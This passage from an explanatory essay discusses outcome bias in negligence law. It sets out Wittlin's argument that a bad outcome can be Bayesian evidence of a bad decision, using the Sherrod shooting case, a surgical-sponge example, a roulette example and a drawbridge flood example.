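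But suppose that after a loss, judges would call the ordinary audit negligent and the elaborate one adequate. The ordinary audit then costs the auditor $50,000 plus an expected $50,000 in damages, while the elaborate one costs him only $75,000, so he will choose the elaborate one. Bigus and Georgiou find that two seemingly obvious remedies, capping damages and holding auditors liable only for gross negligence, generally do not help.

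### When a bad outcome is evidence

Wittlin argues that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. She therefore objects to treating outcome information only as a source of bias. In her example, 100 decisions are bad and 100 are good, and 75 of the bad ones and 25 of the good ones end badly. Of the 100 decisions that end badly, 75 were bad, so someone who learns that a decision ended badly should raise the probability that it was bad from 50% to 75%.

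Wittlin's reasoning resembles Hedden's argument that an outcome can be a clue to what the earlier evidence supported, but she applies it to what courts should let jurors hear. Her main example is Ronald Sherrod, whom a police officer shot dead in a car. The officer testified that Sherrod had reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. Sherrod had no weapon, and a jury awarded his father more than $1.6 million. In 1988 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial, reasoning that the jury should not have known Sherrod was unarmed because the officer could not have known it.

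Dissenting judges replied that evidence that Sherrod was unarmed helped to show how he had moved and whether the officer was telling the truth, and Wittlin agrees. An unarmed man has no gun to reach for, so the evidence makes it less likely that Sherrod moved as the officer described. Excluding it would make jurors rely more on the account of the officer they were judging.

How strongly a bad outcome suggests carelessness depends on how much more often it follows careless work than careful work, and on how common carelessness is. Wittlin compares a heart attack after surgery with a sponge left inside the patient. Suppose one surgical team in ten is careless. If 12% of careless teams' patients and 8% of careful teams' patients have heart attacks, a heart attack should raise the probability of carelessness from 10% to only 14%. If careless teams leave a sponge behind once in 1,000 operations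 and careful teams once in 100,000, a sponge should raise that probability to 92%, even though the heart attack may be the worse injury.

Sometimes an outcome is not evidence of whether a decision was good. Wittlin imagines a father who puts half his children's money on black at roulette. Everyone can calculate that he had a 52.6% chance of losing, so the result doesn't help anyone judge whether he was prudent. Baron and Hershey's bypass case is similar if readers accept that the 8% risk of death reflects everything the physician knew.

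The drawbridge case lies between these extremes. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood was either 5% or 15%, and gives the lower figure a 60% probability, so her overall estimate is 9%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so after learning of one she should be 67% sure of the higher figure. Her estimate should then rise to 11.7%, which is above the 10% line and close to the mock jurors' average of 13%. Much of the mock jurors' shift could therefore be a reasonable conclusion about the river.

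That would not show that the city was negligent. The judge had asked for the probability given the information available when the city decided, and if nobody could have told then which figure was right, 9% was still the proper estimate. The flood would count against the city only if it suggested that officials knew more than they admitted, or that they had misread evidence that a competent person would have understood. Wittlin accepts that this second step is needed before an outcome counts against a defendant.

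Jurors can also count an outcome twice, as the manager did with her late delivery. Every negligence claim involves some harm, and Wittlin thinks jurors may properly let this raise their initial estimate of how likely it is that the defendant was careless. But a juror who starts by assuming that people who get sued have usually done something wrong should not then count the injury again as evidence of carelessness.

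Wittlin would have judges admit evidence of an outcome unless the risk of bias substantially outweighs its value as proof. She would exclude it when the case is close, the outcome proves little and the bias is likely to be strong enough to change the verdict. In the earlier examples, her test favours telling jurors about a sponge or a missing gun, but not telling an expert about a heart attack if the expert already has full records of the operation.

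An expert reviewer could also write an opinion from the records alone, then learn the outcome and state what it changed and why. If she says that careful surgeons almost never cause such an injury, the court can examine that reason. If she can't give a reason, the court still has her first opinion.
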